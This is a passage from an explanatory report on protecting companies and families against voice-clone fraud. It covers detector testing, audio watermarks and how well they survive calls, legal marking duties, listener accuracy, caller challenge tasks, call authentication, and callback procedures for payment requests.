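Genuine calls should be collected with consent, and they should include people who laugh, interrupt, speak with different accents or join over poor connections, in roughly the proportions found in ordinary use. Consent has to cover the sound as well as a transcript. The South Korean carrier LG Uplus used to train its AI only on transcripts of calls made with its ixi-O app, but in 2026 it added the original audio for users who agree (박 [Park], 2026, *LG유플러스 익시오, 통화음성원본 제한적 수집*, "LG Uplus's ixi-O collects original call audio on a limited basis").

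**2. Synthetic voices on the same platform.** Staff who agree to have their voices cloned can hold test calls using several text-to-speech systems and at least one real-time voice converter, since published tests mostly leave out voice conversion. The calls should go through the company's usual apps and phone lines and be recorded where the detector will run. Some of the synthetic audio should go directly into the app and some through a loudspeaker. Some genuine recordings should be played through a loudspeaker too, so the test can show whether the detector is reacting to the voice or to the loudspeaker.

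**3. The buyer sets the threshold using only genuine calls.** It first decides how many false alarms to accept. A company with 200 payment calls a month that can accept two false alarms needs a rate of 1% per call. Suppose it runs the detector on 300 of its 600 genuine payment calls and notes the highest running score any participant reaches in each call. A threshold between the third- and fourth-highest of these scores gives three false alarms in 300 calls, or 1%.

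This method accounts for overlapping windows, repeated checks and several participants because it counts whole calls as they happen. Longer calls tend to have higher peaks, so the sample should match the usual call lengths.

**4. Checking the threshold on calls not used to set it.** If the true false-alarm rate is 1%, the other 300 genuine calls should produce about three alarms. Eight or more would happen only about 1% of the time, so that many would mean the threshold is probably too loose. Kumar and colleagues likewise set the threshold for their timing model on one half of their calls and report results on the other. All of a person's calls should be in the same half, because testing on voices already used to set the threshold can make the detector look better than it is.

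The buyer should then apply the fixed threshold to the synthetic calls and ask for the miss rate, not an EER. *Every Breath You Don't Take* (2024) notes that international standards from ISO and IEC deprecate the EER, although researchers still use it. Small samples also make the miss rate uncertain. If the detector catches 45 of 50 synthetic calls, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 79% to 96%.

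Tests of a detector should report false alarms for each speaker and detections over time. An average false alarm rate of 1% might mean that everyone triggers an occasional alarm or that two employees trigger most of them, which would be unfair to those two and would soon lead colleagues to ignore the alarms. For synthetic calls, the report should give the share detected after 2, 5, 10 and 20 seconds of the impostor's net speech, and the clock time of each alarm. An alarm that comes after the payment instruction should count as a miss if staff can act on the instruction immediately. In meetings, an alarm should count as a detection only if it also identifies the right participant. The results should include any calls the detector declined to score.

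**6. Repeating the test with new generators.** The vendor shouldn't know in advance which generators the buyer will use, and some should be newer than the detector's latest training data. A sharp drop in detection on those would suggest that the protection is likely to wear off quickly. The buyer should also retest genuine voices whenever the vendor updates its model or the buyer changes its meeting software, because either change can shift the scores and make the old threshold wrong. A buyer with permission to keep its original recordings can rerun them through an updated detector in an afternoon, but it needs to record new calls after changing its meeting software.

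## Watermarking synthetic speech

The detectors described so far rely on accidental traces of synthesis, so a new generator or a different codec can defeat them. An audio watermark is an inaudible signal that the generator deliberately adds to its output so that a matching tool can recognise it later. The tool doesn't need earlier samples of the generator's speech, but it only works on speech from generators that add the watermark.

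### How AudioSeal marks speech

*Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) introduced AudioSeal, a watermark from Meta and the French research institute Inria that later studies often use for comparison. It uses two neural networks trained together, one to embed the mark and one to detect it.

The embedding network takes a speech waveform $s$ and produces a second waveform $\delta$ of the same length, which is the watermark. The marked speech is simply the sum of the two:

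$$s_w = s + \delta$$

The watermark has roughly 1/400 of the power of the speech. To keep it inaudible, the training exploits auditory masking: people struggle to hear a quiet sound when a louder one occurs at the same moment in the same frequency range. The software divides the speech and the watermark into tiles, each covering a short window of time $w$ and a band of frequencies $b$. For each tile it calculates how loud the watermark is relative to the speech, then combines the results into a penalty:

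$$l_b^w = \text{Loudness}(\delta_b^w) - \text{Loudness}(s_b^w), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{loud}} = \sum_{b,w} \text{softmax}(l)_b^w \; l_b^w$$

The softmax gives nearly all the weight to the tiles where the watermark stands out most. If the watermark is 30 decibels quieter than the speech in one tile, 28 in another and 10 in a third, the penalty is almost exactly −10. The network can then lower the penalty only by making the watermark quieter in the third tile, since nobody could hear it in the other two anyway and weakening it there has almost no effect on the penalty. In a listening test, marked speech scored 77 out of 100 for quality and the unmarked originals scored 80.

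The detection network gives each of the 16,000 audio samples per second a value between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to carry the mark. In training, San Roman and colleagues replaced random tenths of a second of marked audio with the original speech, silence or another recording, so the network learned where a mark starts and stops. They also applied filters, noise, echo and compression, which taught it to recognise a damaged mark.

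AudioSeal decides whether a whole recording contains the mark by averaging these values and comparing the average with a threshold, 0.5 by default. A short marked stretch of a call would barely raise the average, but applying the threshold to each sample avoids this problem. When one second of a ten-second clip was marked, the flagged and marked stretches had a temporal overlap of 0.99, compared with 0.35 for WavMark, an earlier watermark. That test didn't include the processing that a call adds.

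### Setting the false alarm rate

Some watermarks also carry a message, such as the identity of the model that made the speech. AudioSeal's is 16 bits long. Other tools use the message itself to decide whether a mark is present, by counting how many of the recovered bits match the expected ones. In unmarked speech, each bit should match by chance half the time, so the false alarm rate for a tool that requires at least $m$ of 16 bits is

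$$\sum_{k=m}^{16} \binom{16}{k} \frac{1}{2^{16}}$$

The false alarm rate is about 1.1% for a threshold of 13 matching bits, 0.2% for 14 and 0.002% for all 16. This assumes that unmarked speech produces random bits, which a buyer should check on real calls. AudioSeal's detection score is separate from its message, so the score's false alarm rate has to be measured like any other detector's.

A watermark can also distinguish synthetic speech from genuine recordings that have been through a vocoder, which ordinary detectors confuse. San Roman and colleagues compared AudioSeal with a classifier trained to recognise speech from Voicebox, a Meta speech generator. In the hardest condition, the classifier flagged 19% of the vocoded genuine recordings, while AudioSeal flagged none because the vocoder hadn't added a watermark.

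### SynthID

Google's watermark, SynthID, probably covers more commercial speech than any other. Google DeepMind says the audio version converts the waveform into a spectrogram, a map of how the energy at each frequency changes over time. It adds the mark to the spectrogram and converts the result back into a waveform. Google first used the audio version on music from its Lyria model in November 2023. According to PPC Land's *Explaining SynthID*, SynthID now also marks speech from Gemini 3.5 Live Translate.

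Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao as partners, with Apple to follow, and ElevenLabs says it embeds SynthID in the audio it generates. Anyone can upload a clip to Google's checker, which can report which seconds carry the watermark. The checker suits a saved voicemail, but a live call would need a tool that accepts a continuous stream.

Google DeepMind describes its SynthID watermark as robust to many common modifications. None of the independent tests below included it, so its error rates on call audio are unknown.

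### Which changes destroy a mark

*Deep Audio Watermarks are Shallow* (O'Reilly, Pardo and colleagues, 2025) tested five watermarks on 200 five-second clips of clean speech. The table shows the share of marked clips that each tool recognised at a 1% false alarm rate.

| Change to the speech | AudioSeal | WavMark | Timbre | MaskMark | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus at 24 kilobits per second | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
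| Frequencies above 4 kHz removed | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Simulated room echo | 96% | 98% | 100% | 93% | 83% |
| Noise at 10 dB | 100% | 0% | 85% | 91% | 2% |
| EnCodec, a neural codec, at 24 kilobits per second | 100% | 0% | 68% | 15% | 26% |
| SpeechTokenizer, a neural codec, at 4 kilobits per second | 0% | 0% | 3% | 4% | 37% |

Conventional compression did little damage to most of the watermarks, which is encouraging for today's calls. But O'Reilly and colleagues set a separate detection threshold for each kind of damage, which a tool on a live call couldn't do. With a fixed threshold, the results could be worse.

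The 4 kHz filter only roughly imitates a narrowband phone line, which also removes everything below 300 Hz. Losing these low frequencies may make AudioSeal less reliable. In its developers' tests, AudioSeal caught 82% of marked clips after a harsh high-pass filter, but it also flagged 60% of unmarked ones. However, in *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (Juvela, 2026), it still caught every marked clip after a filter removed everything below 500 Hz. Neither test combined low-pass and high-pass filtering with a phone codec.

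The two independent studies disagree about WavMark. In moderate noise (20 dB), O'Reilly and colleagues detected 4% of its marks, while Juvela, using a different collection of noises, detected 98%. One likely reason is that Juvela's test gave the tool the exact position of each one-second mark, which a tool on a call would have to find itself.

In both studies, low-bitrate neural codecs erased most marks. These codecs discard some of the audio, including the mark, and generate plausible detail in place of what they discard. In Juvela's test, AudioSeal recognised about 1% of marked clips after processing by Mimi, SNAC or NanoCodec, three recent codecs of this kind. Few calls use such codecs today, but O'Reilly and colleagues warn that meeting apps that adopted them to save bandwidth would unintentionally remove the marks.

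Newer designs hold up better against neural codecs but can be weaker against other distortions. Juvela's design, trained with Mimi and SNAC, was recognised in 63% to 98% of clips after each neural codec. It did worse than AudioSeal on the damage that calls already cause, with 69% recognised after the 4 kHz filter, compared with AudioSeal's 100%, and 25% after simulated echo, compared with 82%. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) describes a watermark that survives EnCodec and another neural codec, DAC, but fails with TiCodec. *NeuMark* (2026) reports that AudioSeal and WavMark remain highly competitive under ordinary signal processing but degrade severely under neural codecs.

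Playing marked speech through a loudspeaker can also damage the watermark. Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, played marked clips on a laptop and recorded them again. At half a metre, WavMark and Timbre kept most of their message bits, while most of the seven other schemes did little better than chance. At 2.5 metres and beyond, most schemes recovered fewer than 60% of their bits, compared with 50% for guessing. The study used only five clips per scheme. It also measured only message recovery, so AudioSeal's separate detection score might have survived when its message didn't. An impostor would probably put the loudspeaker close to the phone, so the half-metre result is the most relevant.

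None of these studies tested the noise suppression built into call software. In the closest test, O'Reilly and colleagues tried to remove watermarks with a neural denoiser that regenerates the speech. Even at the denoiser's mildest setting, none of the five watermarks was recognisable in more than 4% of clips. Ordinary noise suppression changes speech less, so it should damage watermarks less, but how much less is unknown.

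Deliberate attacks succeed too. Voice conversion reduced the accuracy of message recovery to about chance in every scheme Wen and colleagues tried it on. *Yours or Mine?* (2025) reports nearly 100% success in replacing a genuine watermark with a forged one. A watermark's message therefore doesn't prove which service made the speech.

### Tests on real calls

None of these experiments sent marked synthetic speech through a real phone line or meeting app. Hao, Gupta and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Ultrasound Watermark*, but the phone app they built marks a genuine caller's speech, so a missing mark is the warning sign. Five people used it on live internet calls during an eight-day study, and the receiving phone recognised the mark for all of them.

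The team also simulated several codecs, with much less reassuring results. The app recognised 98% of marked speech after G.711, a standard telephone codec, and 97% after Opus at 96 kilobits per second. Recognition fell to 8% with Opus at 48 kilobits per second and to 6% with Speex at 16. Even without a codec, the false alarm rate was 19%. AudioSeal survived Opus at 24 kilobits per second, so the weakness may be specific to Hao and colleagues' design, but it shows that a mark can work on one call and fail when the connection gets worse.

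### Why a missing mark proves little

Even a mark that survived every call would leave the problem of impostors whose tools don't add one. The argument runs like this:

1. A checking tool recognises only the marks its developers built it for.
2. A missing mark is therefore good evidence of a genuine voice only if most of the generators that an impostor could use add a mark the tool recognises.
3. People who download a speech model can run it without adding a mark.
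4. An impostor who converts his own voice during a call chooses and runs the software himself, and has every reason to avoid a mark.
5. So a missing mark is weak evidence that a voice is genuine.

How weak depends on the coverage. Let $\pi$ be the share of calls that are synthetic, $c$ the share of those made with a marking generator, and $r$ the chance that the mark survives and the tool finds it. Ignoring false alarms, the share of unmarked calls that are synthetic is

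$$\frac{\pi(1-cr)}{\pi(1-cr) + (1-\pi)}$$

In the earlier example, one of 100 payment requests was synthetic. If 60% of impostors used generators that watermark their output and the tool found 90% of the marks, a call with no detected mark would have a 0.46% chance of being synthetic, down from 1%. If only 10% of impostors used such generators, the chance would be 0.91%, so staff would learn almost nothing from the absence of a detected mark.

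The claim about downloadable models is the easiest to dispute, because a developer can build the mark into the model itself, by training it on marked speech or changing the part that produces the waveform. A user then can't remove the mark by deleting a line of code. O'Reilly and colleagues note that built-in marks have the same weaknesses as marks added afterwards. Built-in marks also don't help with models that people have already downloaded.

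Likely targets could also watermark their own public recordings, in the hope that a clone will inherit the mark. Wen and colleagues found that Timbre's message survived with about 100% of its bits intact when they trained a text-to-speech model on marked speech. But no scheme's message survived when the model imitated a short sample, which is how current cloning systems usually work.

Watermarking offers the least protection against voice conversion, the most useful method for live fraud. An impostor who runs a converter on his own computer controls whether it adds a watermark, and conversion also tends to erase any mark already in the audio. The method suits live fraud because a person speaking through a converter is best able to hold a long conversation.

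### What the EU now requires

The European Union has made marking a legal duty for companies that supply generators. Article 50(2) of its AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format as artificially generated or manipulated. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, adjusted the dates, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026):

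| When the provider put the system on the EU market | Marking duty applies from |
|---|---|
| Before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| On or after 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |

Both dates have now passed. Providers that don't comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The European Commission published guidelines on Article 50 on 20 July 2026, alongside a voluntary code of practice (Net Influencer, *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy*). Other governments have also introduced transparency measures, including Chinese and American ones from 2023 cited by San Roman and colleagues.

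The law should raise the share of commercial synthetic speech that carries a mark, but it will do less for calls than its wording may suggest. A machine-readable label can be in a file's metadata, but a call transmits only the sound, so only a mark in the waveform can reach the listener. The duty also falls on providers, and a labelling rule is unlikely to deter a criminal who runs an old downloaded model.

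### What a mark is good for

Watermarks can expose some misuse. Many people who misuse a voice generator will use a popular commercial service because it is easy to use and sounds good, and some won't know or care that it marks its output. Checking for a mark can take little computation, since AudioSeal's detection network processes the audio in a single pass. O'Reilly and colleagues, despite their results, agree that an imperfect mark can still deter misuse. The published accounts of the frauds described earlier don't name the generators, so it is unclear how many of those voices would have carried a mark.

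A watermark check can also help confirm a detector's alarm. In the earlier example, 48% of the detector's alarms on payment requests were correct. Suppose a watermark check finds 54% of synthetic voices, has a false alarm rate of 0.1% and makes its errors independently of the detector. If it finds a mark on a flagged call, the chance that the voice is synthetic rises to about 99.8%. If it finds none, the chance falls only to about 30%, so staff should still verify the request.

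Like a detector's alarm, a watermark doesn't prove fraud, since a colleague who uses Gemini's live translation in a meeting will also have a watermarked voice.

### Checking for marks in a meeting

The meeting platform is the natural place to check for watermarks, as it is for other kinds of detection. In an end-to-end encrypted meeting, the check would have to run on participants' devices, where the detection network would not stay secret for long. San Roman and colleagues advise keeping the network secret because they found that an attacker with a copy could raise its error rate by about 80% while keeping the audio quality high.

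The platform also needs to recognise marks from many companies. AudioSeal's tool can't read SynthID, so without a common standard the platform must run one tool per scheme, and the false alarms add up. Ten independent tools with a 0.1% false alarm rate each would wrongly flag about 1% of genuine speakers. Several large companies have adopted SynthID, which reduces this problem but leaves the platform dependent on Google for access. A shared scheme also needs secret keys, because a mark that is identical in every clip is easier to estimate and remove. *Latent Audio Watermarking* acknowledges this weakness in its own design.

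Finally, the tool needs enough speech to find the mark. Suppose a bad connection lets it read each bit of a 16-bit message correctly only 70% of the time in any one second, and it takes a majority vote on each bit over several seconds. Requiring 14 matching bits keeps the false alarm rate at 0.2% per check. If the errors are independent, the tool finds the mark 10% of the time after one second of speech, 50% after five seconds and 96% after fifteen. Most of the tests above used clips of five to ten seconds, but saying "yes, go ahead" takes only about one second.

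Researchers have begun to design watermarks for short turns and phone bandwidth. *CallShield* (2026) embeds data in separate 40-millisecond frames of audio sampled at 8 kHz, the rate of a traditional phone line. The data lets the two phones check who is calling, but doesn't label synthetic speech.

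## Checking the caller instead of the sound

Detectors and watermark checks work only if the evidence they look for in the sound survives the call. A company can instead check the caller by giving them a difficult task, authenticating the phone they are using, or confirming their request through another channel. Most people on most calls do none of this and rely on recognising the voice.

### How well people recognise a synthetic voice

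In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people who played an online listening game. In each round, a player heard one English clip, which they could replay freely, and chose "real" or "fake". About half the clips were genuine. The rest came from 138 text-to-speech and voice-conversion systems. The most convincing systems appeared more often, which lowers the average score. Players were right 68.7% of the time.

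Players in the 2026 game recognised 71.2% of the fakes but only 64.1% of the genuine clips. In a 2021 version with 13 older systems, 472 players scored about 73% on both. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of real speech. That is plausible, but the genuine clips probably changed too. Some of those in the 2026 game came from In-the-Wild, whose online recordings vary widely in quality, so the audio may explain part of the drop.

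Listeners' suspicions are too unreliable to act on. If one payment call in 100 is synthetic and a listener doubts 36% of genuine speech, only about 2% of the calls he suspects will be synthetic.

The overall figure for fakes also averages over large differences between generators. Players caught 85.9% of the fakes from ASVspoof 5 but only 61.3% of those from commercial services, which are among the easiest tools for an impostor to get. A detector that Müller and Choong ran alongside the game was right 94.5% of the time, though its training data may have included some of the same generators.

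Practice helped a little. Accuracy was 67.0% in the first five rounds and 71.0% among people who had played more than 15, and it levelled off after about 20 rounds, even though the game revealed the answer each time. Only 136 players were left by round 50, and people who do badly may well give up sooner, in which case the real gain from practice is smaller.

Other studies give similar figures. Müller and Choong cite one that found 73% accuracy in English and Mandarin and little benefit from training, and a meta-analysis that found 62% accuracy on audio. Banerjee and colleagues cite a study by Heiding and colleagues in which people identified AI-generated callers about 70% of the time. Frequent users of AI tools did no better than people who had never used them. In emotionally charged scenarios, more than 36% of people complied with the AI voice.

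An impostor also has to sound like a particular person, and voice clones do this well. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid found that listeners mistook a clone for the real person about 80% of the time.

These figures could be too high or too low for a real call. *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026) points out that researchers usually test listeners without the other cues that everyday conversation provides. A player in a listening game expects fakes, can replay the clip and loses nothing by being wrong, while an employee on a call probably isn't expecting a fake, has to answer while listening and may be afraid of holding up a deal. *PITCH* (Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues, 2024) adds that years of bad phone lines have taught people to make sense of poor sound instead of doubting it. But an employee who knows the real finance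 director may notice an odd phrase or a forgotten project, which a test with strangers' voices can't measure.

### Asking the caller to do something difficult

Voice converters learn mostly from ordinary speech, so they may badly distort unusual sounds. *Deepfake CAPTCHA* (2023) proposed using this weakness to check callers, much as websites use puzzles to keep out bots. The person who takes the call asks the caller to do a task that is easy for a human, and then software or the listener judges the result.

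Mittal and colleagues tested 20 such tasks in 2024. They recorded 100 people performing them, then used FreeVC, an openly available converter, to make each person sound like each of the other 99. This gave them 18,600 genuine recordings and 1.6 million fakes. Their software scores how badly each response came out:

$$\text{degradation} = \frac{1}{3}\left[(1 - C) + W + \left(1 - \frac{R}{5}\right)\right]$$

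$C$ is 1 if a classifier recognises the requested task in the audio and 0 if it doesn't. $W$ is the share of the sentence's word information that the response lost, and $R$ is a predicted quality rating out of 5.

Suppose a bank clerk asks a caller to whisper a sentence. A converter turns the whisper into normal speech ($C = 0$), garbles some words ($W = 0.3$) and sounds mediocre ($R = 3.5$), so the caller scores (1 + 0.3 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.53. A genuine caller whose whisper has $C = 1$, $W = 0.1$ and $R = 4$ scores 0.10. With a threshold of 0.25, which Mittal and colleagues used in one experiment, the software flags only the first caller.

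The table gives the software's AUC (0.5 is no better than guessing) on the full collection, and the accuracy of human listeners on a smaller, harder set of clips before and after they saw the software's verdict.

| Task | Software's AUC | Listeners alone | Listeners with verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speech | 0.56 | 52.2% | 66.7% |
| Speaking over instrumental music | 0.98 | 89.2% | 94.6% |
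| Cupping a hand over the mouth | 0.97 | 84.9% | 91.2% |
| Saying foreign words | 0.97 | 58.5% | 71.3% |
| Whispering | 0.92 | 69.6% | 78.1% |
| Speaking in a high pitch | 0.86 | 84.5% | 90.5% |

Ten of the 20 tasks were of little use. Clapping had an AUC of 0.51, because the converter turned each clap into a burst of noise that the software accepted as a clap. Mittal and colleagues listed humming as a possible task but didn't test it.

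On the harder set, listeners were right 72.6% of the time, or 79.4% after seeing the software's verdict, while the software alone was right 87.7% of the time. Mistaken listeners accepted a correct verdict in only 45% of cases, and listeners who were right switched to a wrong verdict in 30%. Letting the software overrule people when it was more confident gave an accuracy of 84.3% on average, and 88.4% on ordinary speech with no task. The 88.4% is hard to reconcile with the AUC of 0.56, so the selected clips may not have been typical.

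The results would probably be worse on a real call. Volunteers performed the tasks in a browser, and the audio didn't pass through a phone line or a meeting app, where noise suppression could remove the music that the best task depends on. Real people also fail the tasks. Human checkers judged that only 86% of the genuine attempts followed the instructions, and only 43% did when the task was to speak while holding one's nose. A strict check would therefore reject some genuine callers, and Mittal and colleagues acknowledge that it would need adjusting for people with speech impediments. Performing the task well also doesn't confirm a caller's identity.

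The tasks also go out of date quickly. The 2023 proposal relied on nine tasks, but six of them no longer worked against FreeVC when Mittal and colleagues tested them. They argue that some task will always work because generators don't model the physics of the human voice. But a converter may only need enough examples of a task to imitate it, and text-to-speech systems can already whisper on request. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test against the voice converters of 2025 or 2026, so the figures in the table are a poor guide to today's tools.

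The closest recent evidence comes from video and websites. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) tested random gestures in 108 live sessions, some genuine and some using face swaps, and found that certain gestures gave little or no benefit. Response time alone had an AUC of 0.73, but that time included both the software's delay and the person's reaction time. *Robust CAPTCHA Using Audio Illusions in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) used AI to attack seven widely used audio puzzles for websites and found critical weaknesses. Its replacement, based on an auditory illusion, stopped every AI solver, and every person passed on the first try. That would help against a speech agent but not against voice conversion, because a human is listening and can solve the puzzle.

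*The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) suggests asking a speaker to repeat a random phrase. A recording can't do that, but an impostor using a live voice converter can. Such a request might still have exposed the prerecorded meeting at Arup.

It is unclear how people would react to these tasks in a meeting. A task takes about six seconds, and the 100 volunteers mostly said they were willing or very willing to do them. But they had signed up for a study and were recording alone. A call centre can write a task into its script, but a junior accountant is much less likely to ask the finance director to cup a hand over his mouth in front of six colleagues. Staff would least like to ask the people who can order large payments. The tasks might work if everyone did one at the start of certain meetings, so that a request didn't amount to an accusation.

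### Authenticating the call

A caller who uses internet-based software can make a false number appear on the other person's screen. US phone companies have to guard against this with a system called STIR/SHAKEN, which the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal from the US telecoms regulator, describes:

1. The company that puts the call on the network creates a record containing the calling number, its own name and a grade.
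2. It signs the record digitally and sends it along with the call.
3. The company at the other end checks the signature, and can use the result when deciding whether to block or label the call.

Grade A means the first company knows its customer and has verified the customer's link to the number. Grade B means it knows the customer but hasn't verified that link. It gives grade C when it can confirm neither, for example when it passes on a call from abroad.

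Even a correct A grade shows only that the caller may use the number, not who is holding the phone or whether the voice is real. Many calls also arrive without a grade, because the system works only on internet-protocol networks. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), which uses data from the vendor's own customers, found signatures on 54.8% of the calls they received and an A grade on 33.8%. According to TNS (2026), another vendor, 85% of the traffic between the largest US carriers was signed in 2025, compared with 17.5% between smaller ones.

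Phone companies also give grades wrongly. Lingo Telecom gave an A to 3,978 calls with faked numbers that played a synthetic imitation of President Biden's voice. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that faked the numbers of 47 banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and more than half had an A or a B. The FCC proposed in May 2026 to specify what a company must check before it gives each grade. The grades are still of some use, since in the TransNexus data 1.6% of A-graded calls were robocalls, compared with 7.8% of C-graded ones. But they don't apply to WhatsApp, Signal or Zoom, which the impostors used in most of the known frauds.

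Google's Phone app can check a call with the phone it appears to come from. *How Android helps keep you safe from impersonation scams* (Lynch, Kensinger and Schetrit, 2026) announced the feature in June. When a saved contact calls and both people use the app, the contact's phone silently sends an encrypted confirmation over RCS, a messaging standard. If no confirmation arrives, the receiving phone checks with the contact's phone. If that phone reports that it isn't making a call, a warning on the screen advises the user to hang up.

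This works however good the cloned voice is, and it is on by default. But both people need Android 12 or later and Google's Phone, Contacts and Messages apps. The feature covers only calls that fake a saved contact's number, so it misses an impostor who claims to have a new number. The warning also depends on an answer from the real phone, so it presumably won't appear if that phone is switched off. Lynch and colleagues give no error rates.

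Google has added a similar check for banks. According to Google's *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026), when a call seems to come from a participating bank, Android checks with the bank's app and ends the call if the app confirms that the bank isn't calling. Revolut, Itaú and Nubank were the first to take part. Google's *Protect yourself from likely scam calls* describes a stricter rule, under which the phone ends any call the bank can't confirm. This rule would cut off genuine calls whenever the bank's system was down.

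Another feature, on Android, warns people who open a participating finance app while sharing their screen and talking to a number they haven't saved, as Google's *Android expands pilot for in-call scam protection for financial apps* describes.

All of these methods authenticate a number, a phone or an app. To certify that a live human is speaking, a phone would have to sign the sound as it enters the microphone and rule out a loudspeaker as the source. Hao and colleagues' ultrasound app is a step toward this, but its false alarm rate is far too high for everyday use.

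### Confirming the request by another route

A perfect clone of a chief executive's voice doesn't let an impostor answer the chief executive's phone. This is why separate-channel checks work whatever the voice sounds like. Let $v$ be the chance that the voice convinces an employee, $s$ the chance that the employee skips the check, and $c$ the chance that the impostor also controls the second route. The fraud then succeeds with probability

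$$v\,[\,s + (1 - s)\,c\,]$$

Suppose that employees skip 10% of caller checks and that impostors control the second route used in 2% of the rest. If the voice convinces 70% of employees, 8.3% of attempts succeed. If it convinces all of them, 11.8% succeed, compared with 100% if there were no check. Cutting skipped checks from 10% to 2% would lower the 11.8% to 4.0%.

The formula assumes that people won't skip more checks when a fake voice is more convincing, which is optimistic. An employee who is sure he is talking to his boss sees little reason to call back. The check therefore has to be compulsory for certain requests, such as a payment to a new account, even when nobody is suspicious.

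**Calling back** means ending the call, or leaving it open, and phoning the person on a number the company already had, not one supplied by the caller or by the email or invitation that led to the call. In both the Fideuram fraud and the 2025 Singapore fraud, the victim heard from a second person, a supposed lawyer, but the impostors had provided him. Calling back can fail if a criminal has taken over the real person's phone line or altered the company directory. Replying to the executive's messaging account is weaker, because the criminal may have used that account to start the fraud.

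**Agreed words** suit families, who can't look up a relative in a directory. The FBI advises families to choose a secret word in advance, and to hang up and call a number they have found themselves. Asking for the word is quick because it doesn't require a second call. But anyone who hears the word can reuse it, so it is no longer secure once someone says it in a recorded or transcribed meeting. People may also forget it when they think a child is in danger. Personal questions need no preparation, but a criminal may find the answers on social media.

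**Second approval** means that another person must release the payment, which helps only if that person checks the request independently. An approver who takes a colleague's word that the chief executive asked for the payment in a meeting hasn't done so. At Fideuram, several people in the finance department were presumably involved, but the instruction came from their own chairman. Approving each payment separately would have given Arup 15 chances to stop the fraud, as long as the approver hadn't been persuaded at the first one.

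There seems to be no published trial of how much voice fraud these checks prevent, so the case for them rests mainly on the reasoning above. They also take time. Mittal and colleagues recommend calling back and asking personal questions when the caller claims to be a relative, but they consider the problem much harder for banks and insurers, whose contact centres handle enormous numbers of calls.

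### Two minutes in a meeting

Suppose that in a seven-person video meeting, the finance director, or someone who looks and sounds like him, asks Priya, who handles payments, to send €380,000 to a new supplier before noon. At about the same time, the company's detector flags his audio. Chinchmalatpure and colleagues suggest responding to a live alarm with more verification, a safer channel or a human review. The company can use all three, and its first steps would be the same if the request were merely odd and there had been no alarm.

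| Time | Who | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00–0:15 | Priya | Says that payments to new accounts need a confirmation call, and doesn't pay |
| 0:15–0:40 | Priya | Messages the treasurer, who isn't in the meeting, with the amount, the account and the name of the person asking |
| 0:15–2:00 | Host | Notes the time and the flagged account, and moves the discussion away from anything confidential |
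| 0:40–2:00 | Treasurer | Phones the finance director on the number in the company directory |

Only Priya and the host should see the alarm. A banner visible to everyone would warn an impostor and embarrass a genuine director, who may just have a bad connection or be using live translation. Priya's explanation is true whether or not the director is genuine, so she can give it without accusing anyone.

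She shouldn't ask the others in the meeting whether he sounds right. They would be wrong about as often as the players in the listening game, and in the Arup meeting the others were all fake. She should still do the check if she recognises his voice, because the listeners who kept their wrong answers after a correct verdict were just as confident in what they heard.

If the finance director is really in the meeting, he answers his phone and confirms the payment. The treasurer can then approve it, and the host reports a false alarm so the company can review the detector's threshold. The whole check takes a minute or two.

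He often won't answer, since people in meetings silence their phones. The payment then waits, even past noon. Meanwhile, the treasurer can try an assistant or a colleague sitting near him, again using contact details from the directory. An impostor will mainly use urgency to get around this procedure, so the company needs to tell staff in advance that nobody will be blamed for missing a deadline because of a check.

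If he answers and knows nothing about the meeting, the treasurer tells Priya and the host by phone. The host ends the meeting, and the security team saves the invitation, messages and any recording. Priya checks whether anyone has already paid the new account and, if so, phones the bank before doing anything else. In the 2025 Singapore case, alerting the bank a day after the transfer was still early enough to save the money.
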